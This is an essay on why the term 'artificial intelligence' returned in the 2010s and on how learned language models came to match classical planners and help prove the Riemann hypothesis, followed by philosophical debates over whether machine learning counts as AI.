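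*We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019), an article in MIT Technology Review, tracks the words used in papers that researchers had filed under AI. The magazine downloaded every abstract from 1993 to November 2018 in the artificial intelligence section of arXiv, a website for sharing papers. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" had some of the largest declines, and "data", "network" and "performance" had some of the largest increases. Machine learning took over in the late 1990s and early 2000s, neural networks became more common from the early 2010s, and reinforcement learning followed a few years later.

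Hao explains the first of these shifts by the cost of writing rules, which is probably part of it. But authors choose which section to post in, so the words would have shifted in much the same way if neural network researchers had begun to post their papers under AI, even if every logician had carried on as before. Separating these explanations would require following individual authors to see whether they changed their methods or only where they posted. Hao also warns that the collection contains only a fraction of each year's work.

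Katz counted mentions of "artificial intelligence" in Factiva, a database of news and other publications, and in NeurIPS papers. The Factiva mentions surged in the late 2000s and rose most sharply in 2013, when "big data" was already popular. The share of NeurIPS papers containing the phrase roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Both measures are crude. The Factiva figures are raw totals, so they also rise when the database adds publications, and a conference paper that mentions AI once counts as much as one about AI throughout.

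On both measures, the rise began before AlexNet, and an editor's letter from 2008 supports this. In it, the computer scientist James Hendler observed that companies had warmed to the term "AI" again, and warned that another AI winter could come in the 2010s.

*Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a column by Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM, reproduces a chart from Google's Ngram service, which tracks how often phrases appear in scanned books. During the 2010s, "machine learning" overtook first "artificial intelligence" and then "computer science". "Artificial intelligence" also became more common, but more slowly. The chart doesn't show what writers meant by these phrases, and it counts a book about robots in films the same as a textbook.

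### Why the old name came back

The simplest explanation is that machine learning systems had begun to do what AI researchers had always wanted machines to do. Recognising objects, for example, was an old goal. Katz cites a 1966 memo from MIT's AI group which gave the impression that a significant part of a visual system could be built in a summer. Caramiaux and Donnarumma say that "machine learning" no longer seemed comprehensive enough after AlphaGo's victory at Go. They also think the name "AI" helped to attract research money and business.

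After Deep Blue's victory, people stopped counting chess as AI, an example of what is called the AI effect. Success at images and Go did the opposite and made people more willing to speak of AI, probably because closely related networks worked on photographs, speech, translation and board games. That breadth was much closer than Deep Blue to what the founders had hoped for. The success of the new methods explains why people talked about them more, but the methods already had a name, "deep learning", which Hinton had been using since 2006. Their success therefore doesn't explain why people went back to "artificial intelligence", a term from 1955.

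Haigh explains the change of name by describing AI as a brand. He thinks all academic fields are a little like brands, so he does not mean this as an insult, but he finds the scope of AI unusually vague. In his lecture slides, people use the name to sell research projects to funders, degrees to students and startups to investors. Buyers assume from the name that a product has qualities they would otherwise have to check for themselves. The name can also stay the same when the thing it refers to changes, as Netflix kept its name when it moved from posting DVDs to streaming.

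Haigh is puzzled that computing companies gave new technology an old name, "AI", which had decades of broken promises behind it. They normally give old ideas new names to make them sound exciting, as when they replaced "electronic data processing" with "management information systems" and later sold "knowledge management". He attributes the choice of "AI" to science fiction, because "machine learning" sounds technical, while almost everyone has met artificial intelligence in films, books and games. He raised the link to science fiction as a question in his 2023 slides and was convinced of it by the time of the column.

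Science fiction can explain why people preferred the name "AI" to "deep learning", but not why the name returned when it did. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, yet companies still avoided the name in the 1990s. The success of machine learning in the 2010s probably made it respectable again. Haigh's own column describes how machine learning exceeded expectations in one application after another during that decade.

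The brand thesis also relies on his view, stated on the page for his *AI History Project*, that there is very little technical continuity in what people have called AI since the 1950s. This is true of the methods that dominated each period, but AlexNet descends from the perceptron and AlphaGo used tree search, so there is more continuity than we would expect if AI were only a brand.

Katz attributes the change mainly to companies, and argues that "AI" became a new cover for "big data", a vision that Silicon Valley had been promoting for years. The systems all used expensive computing power to analyse huge centralised collections of data, and a few companies had most of both. Those companies hired the academics, sponsored their conferences and dominated discussion in the press. Katz doubts that faster computers fully explain the change, because people had explained the neural network revival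 of the 1980s in the same way. Seymour Papert thought at the time that the revival also needed a sociological explanation.

The hiring is documented, and it must have helped to spread the name. But companies always want a name that sells. They adopted "AI" in the early 1980s and dropped it a few years later for that reason, so their interest alone cannot explain why the name began to sell again. They also had a practical reason to hire these particular people, whose neural networks were soon used in products at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu. Katz's low opinion of what the systems could do now looks wrong, but the argument about companies does not depend on it.

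Cardon and colleagues call the return of the name "AI" "an interesting enigma". Their history describes how a defeated group of researchers took over the field that had expelled them. Between 2005 and 2008, a small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio set out to win the machine learning community back to neural networks from support vector machines. The usual complaint about neural networks was that their measure of error was not convex. A convex measure of error is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps going downhill always reaches the bottom. A neural network's measure of error has many valleys, and training may end in a poor one. When NeurIPS turned down the group's papers in 2007, the group drove participants to its own meeting in a Vancouver hotel, where LeCun gave a talk called "Who Is Afraid of Non-convex Loss Functions?"

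This account explains well how neural networks came to dominate machine learning. It explains the name less well, because neural network researchers were competing with other machine learning researchers, not with the symbolic school. The best argument that it does explain the name is that neural network researchers thought they had solved AI's original problem and were entitled to its name. In a 2017 interview that Cardon and colleagues quote, Hinton said that people who took thoughts to be symbolic expressions had "made a huge mistake". This shows how Hinton saw the old dispute, but not that he or his allies brought the name back. The study's new interviews are with three French researchers, all of whom had taken part in the revival.

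### How to tell the explanations apart

Most likely, machine learning's results made the name "AI" believable again, and companies and journalists then preferred it to "deep learning" because the public already knew it.

If the term "AI" was mainly for outsiders, we would expect a team to write "convolutional network" in its paper and "AI" in the press release about it. If researchers had come to think of their systems as intelligent, we would expect "AI" to start appearing in papers and press releases at about the same time. Comparing the two for the same systems, year by year, would show which explanation fits better. AlexNet fits the first, but it is a single case.

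The order of events could also help distinguish these explanations. If companies drove the change, the name should appear in job titles and laboratory names before it appears in papers. Mentions of AI at NeurIPS rose from 2005, which seems to count against this, although Katz notes that Google, Facebook and Twitter were already sponsoring the conference before those mentions peaked. If neural network researchers were reclaiming a field they had lost, the veterans among them should have started calling their work AI before colleagues who used other kinds of machine learning. Old CVs and laboratory web pages could show whether they did.

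The most useful cases are those where only one of the causes was present. The agency SHIFT said its clients wanted the AI label without the technology, so the name could spread among sellers without any new technical ability. However, SHIFT was describing its own clients and gave no numbers.

By contrast, AI researchers had long refused to count most chatbots as AI, even though they closely resemble the talking machines of science fiction. In a book published in 2021, Michael Wooldridge wrote that most chatbots relied on keywords and canned scripts, as the program ELIZA had in the 1960s, and that "chatbots of this kind are not AI". In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that had learned from text instead of following a script. Haigh writes that people at his university who mention artificial intelligence now almost certainly mean systems of that sort.

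## Learned systems that reason and plan, 2022 to 2026

When ChatGPT appeared, it could discuss plans much better than it could make them. Language models then failed at block-stacking puzzles that STRIPS-style planners had solved for decades. By 2026 the best language models solved about as many planning problems as the best conventional planners, and one had found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Planning and theorem proving had been central to symbolic AI, so these results raise the question of what remains of its methods.

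### Training a language model

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. IBM's speech group had estimated similar probabilities by counting how often one word follows another. Counting fails for longer passages because almost any sequence of twenty words is new. A neural network can still make a good prediction by using what it learned from similar passages.

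Most large language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers. Its main component, attention, compares the current token's list with those of earlier tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average information from the earlier tokens. In "Anna dropped the hammer because it", the network might give "hammer" most of the weight when it processes "it".

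The text supplies the correct answers for training. Suppose the next word after "the hammer is in the" is "shed", and the model gave "shed" a probability of 1/8. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, −log₂(1/8) = 3. Backpropagation adjusts the network to make "shed" more likely there. If the probability rises to 1/4, the penalty falls to 2. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Good prediction often requires skills beyond grammar. For example, a model that can multiply will better predict what follows "17 × 24 =".

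A model trained only on prediction might respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore pay people to write good answers and train the model to predict those. People also compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score that matches their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

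If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the network predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way. The method's weakness is that the scores only estimate what people like, and people sometimes like a confident wrong answer.

A computer can check the answers to some problems, so people don't have to rate them. If a model writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two reach the right answer, a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 for each wrong one gives an average of 0.25. In a simple version of the method, the two correct solutions are 0.75 above average and the other six are 0.25 below it. Training makes every token in the correct solutions more likely and every token in the others less likely, in proportion to these differences. This is crude,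 since a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, but over many problems good steps appear more often in correct solutions. If all eight solutions are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the model learns nothing from that problem.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model it had trained on problems with checkable answers, without any human-written solutions. During training, the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%. Its solutions also became much longer, although nobody had programmed it to write more.

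### Reasoning before answering

Longer solutions help because the network does only a limited amount of computation for each token. If it has to answer "17 × 24" at once, it must do all the work before it writes the first digit. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, each step is easier, and the written text serves as working memory when it adds the two results to get 408. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, many models have written thousands of tokens of this kind before answering. They can also abandon an approach that fails and try another.

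Another way to use more computation is to make several attempts. If a model solves a problem in 30% of independent attempts, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. One still has to identify the correct attempt, which can be done by running tests on a computer program or by taking the most common answer to a numerical problem. DeepSeek's model reached 87% on the competition problems when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers to each. This method doesn't help when a model keeps making the same mistake.

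All this is close to Newell and Simon's account of problem solving, in which a system generates candidates and changes them until one passes a test. The heuristics are now in the network's weights. But the method has no guarantee like A\*'s, because nothing ensures that the model will ever try the right approach.

### Planning tests

Planning problems are a good test of this kind of reasoning because a program can check every step of a plan and researchers can make the problems as large as they like. They usually write the problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its preconditions and effects, much as STRIPS did. Drew McDermott, who had warned in 1984 that AI might collapse, led the design of PDDL in the late 1990s.

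PlanBench, a set of planning tests that Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published in 2023, includes puzzles with up to five blocks. Some versions disguise the puzzle with misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. This doesn't affect a conventional planner, which uses names only to tell things apart. Early language models solved a minority of the ordinary puzzles and almost none of the disguised ones, which suggested that they relied on familiar words and remembered examples. In 2024 the same group found that an early version of o1 solved 98% of the ordinary puzzles but only 53% of the disguised ones.

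Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). They generated 45 new problems for each of eight kinds of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, running an elevator and pushing boxes around a grid. Some problems had hundreds of blocks. Each language model had one attempt per problem and could not use other software. A separate program checked its plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per problem on one processor core. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, objects and relations.

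| System | Type | Solved, ordinary names (of 360) | Solved, disguised names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | language model | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | language model | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | planner | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | language model | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | language model | 157 | 93 |
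| GPT-4.1 (2025) | language model | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | language model | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar had each won a track of the 2023 competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over them is too small to show that it is the better planner. It solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu in four of the eight kinds of task and fewer in the other four, so a different selection of tasks could have reversed the order. It solved 44 problems about making sandwiches for children with allergies, compared with Scorpion Maidu's 23, but only 16 about coordinating planetary rovers, compared with 31. The improvement over GPT-3.5, which had solved nothing, is not in doubt.

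The disguised problems are the better evidence that a model works from the rules it receives. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random strings in four kinds of task and never did in the other four. Disguising the names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group, whereas it should have lost more in the second group if its success depended on recognition. In one kind of task, delivering packages, it solved four more problems with the names disguised, which suggests that chance can shift these counts by a few problems. It also wrote substantially more on disguised problems, so it used more computation and still did slightly worse.

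In block-stacking problems, Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the required towers from the bottom up. This gives the shortest plan for the three-block puzzle that had been difficult for early planners, but it generally wastes moves by taking apart towers that are already partly right. Corrêa and colleagues counted any valid plan as a solution, and they write that conventional planners are still decisively ahead at finding the shortest one. The planners typically needed only seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gigabytes to run. A conventional planner is still the sensible choice for a warehouse that solves the same kind of problem all day.

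### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians have a stricter way to check an argument. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) attributes to David Hilbert a definition of a proof as a list of statements. Each statement B must be an axiom or follow from two earlier statements, A and "A implies B". A program can check a step just by comparing patterns of symbols, whatever the symbols mean. Finding a proof is much harder because it requires choosing among countless permitted steps.

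Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, in a richer logic than Hilbert's. A component called the kernel checks each step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that more than 700 people have contributed to Mathlib, Lean's library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Translating a proof into a form that software can check used to be slow. Hales notes that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had already proved on paper.

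The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, had not been proved. It states that the zeta function, which takes complex numbers, equals zero only where the real part of the input is 1/2, with some trivial exceptions. The location of these zeros determines how closely mathematicians can estimate the number of primes up to a given size. In August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) that its model Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Claude showed that at least 67.2% of the zeros obey it, up from 41.6%, but the company did not expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

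On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account, in which he gives Claude most of the credit for the later steps and himself credit for the direction. Alpöge had planned to combine two ideas that worked together in a simpler setting, and he picked the setting in which to try them on the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Among other contributions, Claude chose the length of a chain of constructions on which the argument depends, a choice Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians. They also formalized the argument in Lean. This account comes from only one participant, and he works for the company that makes Claude.

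Such guidance is not always necessary. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report contrasting Alpöge's months of work with a large set of results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

Lean contributed no ideas to the proof, but it gave other people a reason to believe it. Alpöge released 17 million lines of code and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after checking four things:

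1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

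People must judge whether a statement written in Lean matches the theorem it is meant to express. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it but would not detect that the statement was the wrong one. Buzzard also found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem.

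Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the results depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, which also passed. Such drastic rewriting is safe because the checker verifies the new proof independently of the old one.

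Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it by computer. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with AI tools, had 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove. In *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (Golden, 2026), Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University says that a proof that passes the computer's check will very probably satisfy him too, but adds, "I have to do the work."

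### What became of symbolic methods

The view that learning has replaced symbolic methods has a lot of support. In *Is Mathematics Obsolete?*, Avigad (2025), a logician at Carnegie Mellon, describes how learned systems took over language processing, image recognition and models of human thought. He also reports that the university's web pages on AI did not contain the word "logic", although Herbert Simon had once made logic central to several departments there. The planning results extend this shift to a core area of symbolic AI, since Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the planners without running any search program. Proofs don't seem to require a formal language either. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) says that AI has become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

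Yet in both planning and mathematics, people relied on symbolic programs to check the answers. They had good reason to, since three papers in OpenAI's October release, all without Lean code, had to be retracted because of a sign error. So learning has mostly replaced the handwritten guidance that told symbolic programs what to try, but it has not replaced exact checking. Conventional search also still has the advantage where cost or a guarantee matters.

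That division of labour is the main evidence that the two approaches have merged. For example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used Lean in its reinforcement learning, so the symbolic checker helped to train the network as well as to judge its final answers. The Tau Ceti project, which is building a library on top of Mathlib, divides the work in a similar way. According to Lean's website, people set the direction, AI writes and reviews the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

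Some planning researchers have combined the methods differently, by having a language model write a program that solves a whole class of problems. *GenePlan* (2026) improved such programs through a process modelled on evolution. Their plans scored 0.91 on average, where 1 means as short as the best known plan, against 0.93 for the conventional planner Fast Downward. The programs run without the language model, which avoids much of the cost that Corrêa and colleagues describe. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) found that programs written by language models competed with conventional planners on easy kinds of problem. On harder ones, it worked better to have the model write a heuristic, a function that estimates how good a situation is, to guide a search as in A\*.

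In the Riemann proof, Lean rejected any step in Claude's reasoning that didn't follow, which made an argument of 17 million lines possible. "Merged" is a reasonable word for this, though it may be too strong if the question is where the ideas came from, because Claude used Lean as a tool. Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026) describes how proof checkers let people split a problem into small pieces, solve them separately and put them back together with confidence.

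Another possibility is that the networks themselves have learned to manipulate symbols. A model that reasons in writing creates expressions, changes them and acts on the results, which is much of what Newell and Simon required of a physical symbol system. Gemini's 231 disguised problems show that it can do this with symbols it has never seen, following rules it has just read. Some evidence also comes from inside networks, where Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described parts of transformers called induction heads in 2022. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, an induction head makes B more likely the next time A appears. This works even when A and B are random strings, so the head acts on the pattern and not on what the strings mean.

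However, every language model that solved any of the ordinary problems solved fewer when the names were disguised, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. This shows that the models also use the meanings of names. It doesn't show that they don't manipulate symbols, because people also find puzzles harder when the names are meaningless, and Newell and Simon considered people symbol systems. The drop has also shrunk, from 41% for DeepSeek-R1 to 26% for GPT-5 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

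A better objection is that we can't tell from the symbols a network writes how it produces them. The network multiplies and adds continuous quantities, as the perceptron did, and induction heads are a very simple mechanism compared with what a long proof needs. The claim is therefore most convincing when it covers both the network and its written text, and it is still open whether it holds for the network alone.

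Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that AI can solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A PDDL problem lists every action and states exactly what counts as success, while a wedding planner has to find out what the couple want and guess which guests will come.

If networks do manipulate symbols, then Newell and Simon were partly right. Their hypothesis allowed for learned rules, although most researchers who followed them expected to write the rules by hand.

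## The arguments over whether machine learning is AI

In 2026 a language model found most of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Some people still deny that such systems are AI, while others now use "AI" only for them. They disagree partly about what the systems can do and partly about what the term should mean, and the same person often argues about both at once.

### AI as a goal

The most direct case for counting machine learning as AI comes from John McCarthy, who chose the name. In his 2007 account, McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". He thought that people, many animals and some machines have it, in varying kinds and degrees. Together with his definition of AI as the science and engineering of making intelligent machines, this gives a short argument:

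1. AI is the attempt to make machines that can achieve goals in the world.
2. The attempt may use any method, including methods that no person or animal uses.
3. Machine learning is such a method.
4. Therefore machine learning is part of AI.

McCarthy had spent his career on logic, so he was not promoting his own work when he included learning in AI. He complained that learning programs could represent very little of what they might need to learn. He also expected a "child machine", which improves by reading and from experience, to work eventually, although programs in 2007 did not understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models get most of their abilities from text, so it would be hard to exclude them from AI on McCarthy's terms.

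The third premise is the weak point. A biologist who fits a line to measurements of leaves uses a technique from machine learning textbooks, but is not trying to make a machine achieve anything. The argument therefore shows only that machine learning belongs to AI when people use it for AI's goal.

Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *A clarification of misconceptions, myths and desired status of artificial intelligence*, also distinguish AI by its aims. In their scheme, AI is traditionally for complex questions, machine learning for data with many variables, and statistics for simple, well-defined questions. They put linear regression under statistics and neural networks under AI, but point out that neural networks don't fit there because people had mostly used them to answer simple questions, such as which category an image belongs to. Which token comes next, the only question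 a language model is formally used to answer, is still a simple one, but a long series of those answers can make up a proof, so the simplicity of the question is a poor guide to what the system can do.

McCarthy's definition also sets no lower limit on what counts as AI. Russell and Norvig's has the same weakness, so it covers thermostats. But defining AI by a goal explains how researchers could replace nearly all of the field's methods and still be working on the same thing.

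### Pearl on curve fitting

Judea Pearl brought probability into AI with his Bayesian networks and later became a critic of deep learning. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he is quoted as saying that "All the impressive achievements of deep learning amount to just curve fitting". His argument is roughly this:

1. A program that fits curves to data learns which things tend to occur together.
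2. That knowledge alone cannot settle what would happen if somebody intervened, or what would have happened if they had acted differently.
3. Intelligence requires answers to such questions.
4. Therefore curve fitting alone does not produce intelligence.

Pearl calls the second premise a mathematical fact, and an invented example shows why. A lender offers payment reminders to 200 borrowers. Of the 100 who sign up, 80 repay, and of the 100 who don't, 50 repay. The lender wants to know how many would repay if everyone got reminders.

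If the reminders cause the difference, the answer is 80%. But perhaps half the borrowers are well organised, and 90% of them repay, against 40% of the others, with or without reminders. If 80 of the organised borrowers and 20 of the others signed up, the results are exactly the same: 72 + 8 = 80 repayments with reminders and 18 + 32 = 50 without. In that case, sending reminders to everyone would change nothing:

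P(repaid | reminder) = 0.8

P(repaid | do(reminder)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65

Pearl's "do" marks an action someone takes rather than a fact someone observes. Both explanations would still fit if the lender added a million more borrowers to its records of reminders and repayments. To choose between them, the lender needs either an experiment or a causal model that includes the other factors affecting repayment, with data on those factors. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018) made the same point with a simpler example, writing that machine learning programs could not determine whether a rooster's crow makes the sun rise or the other way around.

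The second premise is sound, but it applies only to programs that observe. Pearl said in 2018 that all current machine learning work was in "diagnostic mode", like labelling pictures of cats and tigers. That was too strong, since DeepMind's Atari network had learned by moving a joystick and seeing what happened. The lender could do the same by sending reminders to borrowers chosen at random. Language models are a harder case, because they learn from text that includes reports of experiments and explanations of causes. A model can therefore answer the question about the rooster, but it is difficult to tell from such a familiar example whether it has a causal model or has only learned what people say about roosters. An unfamiliar example with made-up causes would be a better test.

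Pearl treated deep learning as part of AI but denied that it had reached the field's goal. He described AI as "currently split" between people excited by neural networks and people who had worked outside statistical learning. According to Axios' *AI pioneer proposes new roadmap to intelligent machines*, he thought deep learning had produced machines with "truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". By that standard his own Bayesian networks weren't intelligent either, and he more or less agreed, calling tools for prediction and diagnosis the tip of human intelligence.

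Judea Pearl also told Quanta Magazine that he was very impressed by how many problems curve fitting had solved. He said the next step was a robot scientist that could plan an experiment and answer open scientific questions.

### Jordan on a new branch of engineering

Michael Jordan, who worked in both machine learning and statistics, argued in his April 2018 essay *Artificial Intelligence — The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* that most of what people called AI was machine learning. He thought much of its value lay in systems that combine data, computers and people, for instance in medicine, commerce and transport, and that building them safely required a new branch of engineering, much as civil engineering grew out of physics. He objected to the name "AI" because it drew attention to imitating human intelligence and led people to neglect this engineering, so he wanted to keep the two projects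 apart. *ai as engineering discipline* (2018) reprints passages from the essay.

Jordan's main example came from his own family. During his wife's pregnancy, an ultrasound scan showed white spots around the fetus's heart, a sign of Down syndrome, and a geneticist put the risk at 1 in 20. A further test could settle the question, but it had a roughly 1 in 300 chance of killing the fetus. Jordan found that the evidence about white spots came from a British study done a decade earlier on a lower-resolution machine. He suspected the newer machine was picking up noise. The geneticist replied that this would explain why diagnoses had increased when the new machine arrived.

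This example is a good argument for the engineering discipline. The AI researcher Barbara Grosz, in *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"* (2019), calls the need for this discipline Jordan's most important point and agrees that people have failed to separate engineering from the effort to understand intelligence. But the example does not support Jordan's complaint about the name, because the British study was ordinary medical statistics, and the doctors relied on it too much without anyone calling it AI.

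Jordan's division was also easier to make in 2018, when commercial systems such as film recommenders were largely separate from work on imitating human abilities, such as playing Go. Companies now sell language models that converse, write and solve problems as people do, and build them into the kinds of systems Jordan was worried about. Those models need the engineering discipline he called for, whether or not they count as AI. Hawley quotes a more modest complaint from Jordan, that people use "AI" as an "intellectual wildcard" that makes it hard to reason about what a technology will do. That complaint still seems right, but accepting it doesn't require excluding machine learning from AI.

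### Chiang on applied statistics

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang proposed renaming artificial intelligence "applied statistics". In a Financial Times interview, partly reproduced in Gruber (2023), he endorsed a joke that defines artificial intelligence as "A poor choice of words in 1954", though the earliest known use of the term is from 1955. Chiang argued that words such as "learn", "understand" and "know" lead people to see sentience in chatbots that have none. He thought that chatbots draw on a statistical analysis of a large body of text, and that an accurate name would describe this without encouraging the illusion of sentience. In a longer passage quoted by Grimmett, he called the results "genuinely amazing" but said that nobody wants to use his term because it is "not as sexy".

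Haigh replied in Communications of the ACM that Chiang's description fit most current systems but not the history of AI. The approaches that dominated the field from the 1960s to the 1980s did not draw on statistics or probability. If McCarthy had called the field "applied statistics" in 1955, the name would have been wrong for the Logic Theorist, STRIPS and most expert systems.

Even for current systems, Chiang's term, "applied statistics," is less informative than he suggests. It covers both a pollster's margin of error and a model that proves theorems. It also leaves out what models learn through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked. Chiang may well be right that the usual words mislead people about sentience, but his term could mislead them about what the systems can do.

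In January 2025 Chiang told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that language models reasoned no more than a telephone switchboard did. He made the testable prediction that more data and computing power would make them better at reproducing patterns found online but not capable of actual reasoning, because the problem seemed fundamental to their architecture.

Results since then count heavily against this. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 231 planning problems in which the names were random strings, and Claude contributed decisive steps to a proof that nobody had found in 167 years, so it could not have copied those steps. Someone could still deny that this is reasoning on the grounds that only a conscious being can reason, but that would be a claim about the meaning of "reasoning", and no test of ability could count for or against it.

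Chiang also said that giving a language model reliable tools, such as a calculator, does not make the model reliable. That is true, but people can still rely on a proof that Lean has accepted, however many mistakes the model made while producing it.

### Bender on the term itself

The linguist Emily Bender thinks the argument over what belongs in AI starts from a bad question. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia article, writes that the term "does not refer to a coherent set of technologies and it never has". Her argument has three premises:

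1. People apply "AI" to unrelated systems, which among other things predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, recommend products, match photographs of faces and generate text.
2. Attempts to say what these have in common rely on human intelligence, which is itself poorly defined.
3. The shared name suggests that one flexible technology does all these things, when people built each system for its own purpose.

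She concludes that writers should say which technology they mean. Luccioni and LaCroix reached a similar conclusion from people's loose usage.

One reply is that a word can name a purpose rather than a technology. "Medicine" covers surgery, vaccination and physiotherapy, which have little in common technically, yet nobody concludes that the word is meaningless. Bender could answer that people agree much more about what health is than about what intelligence is, and that nobody sells "medicine" as a single product. The comparison therefore supports using "AI" as the name of a field more than as a label on a product.

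Bender accepts "AI" as the name of a research field. She lists NeurIPS and the International Conference on Machine Learning among its main conferences, and describes statistical methods as one of the two approaches that people in the field have tried. She and McCarthy therefore agree that machine learning belongs to the field, but they disagree about whether the field's name is useful for describing what it produces.

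Her third premise has become less accurate. She lists translation software and language models as separate technologies, but people now use the same language model to translate, write programs, solve planning problems and prove theorems. That model is much closer to one flexible technology than anything on her list was ten years earlier. The premise still holds for a face-matching system or a program that recommends films, and the success of chatbots gives a buyer no reason to trust either.

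### When "AI" means only machine learning

Some people take the opposite view, that only machine learning is AI. Darius and colleagues note that work on symbolic AI continued with little public attention. One example is the Semantic Web, a proposal by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, to make the contents of the internet easier for machines to process. It turned out to be more useful for connecting separate stores of data inside companies. Hawley gives the tax program TurboTax as an example of a classic expert system. It asks a series of questions and does the work of an accountant, but few of its users would have said they were using AI.

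"AI" can have an even narrower meaning. Haigh observes in Communications of the ACM that people now associate AI with systems that generate text and images, so even neural networks for protein folding and drug discovery have lost public attention, at least for a time.

The argument for this usage is that words mean what people use them to mean, so if almost everyone who says "AI" in 2026 means a learned system, that is what "AI" now means. This is correct as a guide to reading a newspaper headline. But AI researchers and students use the term too, and their courses still include search and planning. The narrow meaning also leads to mistakes about the past, such as Chiang's idea that "applied statistics" would have suited the field in the 1950s.

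The narrow meaning is also recent. Michael Wooldridge wrote in his 2021 book that many machine learning experts would be surprised, and possibly irritated, to have their work called AI, because to them AI was a long list of failed ideas. Haigh thinks this description was already out of date when the book appeared.

### Four cases

Each position implies a question to ask about a system, and the table applies these questions to four examples. Most of the answers are inferences from what each person argued, because only some of these people wrote about the systems in the table.

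| Question | Deep Blue | A linear regression | AlphaGo | A language model that proves a theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it an attempt to make a machine achieve goals? (McCarthy) | Yes | Depends on its use | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have a causal model? (Pearl) | Only of chess | No | Only of Go | Disputed |
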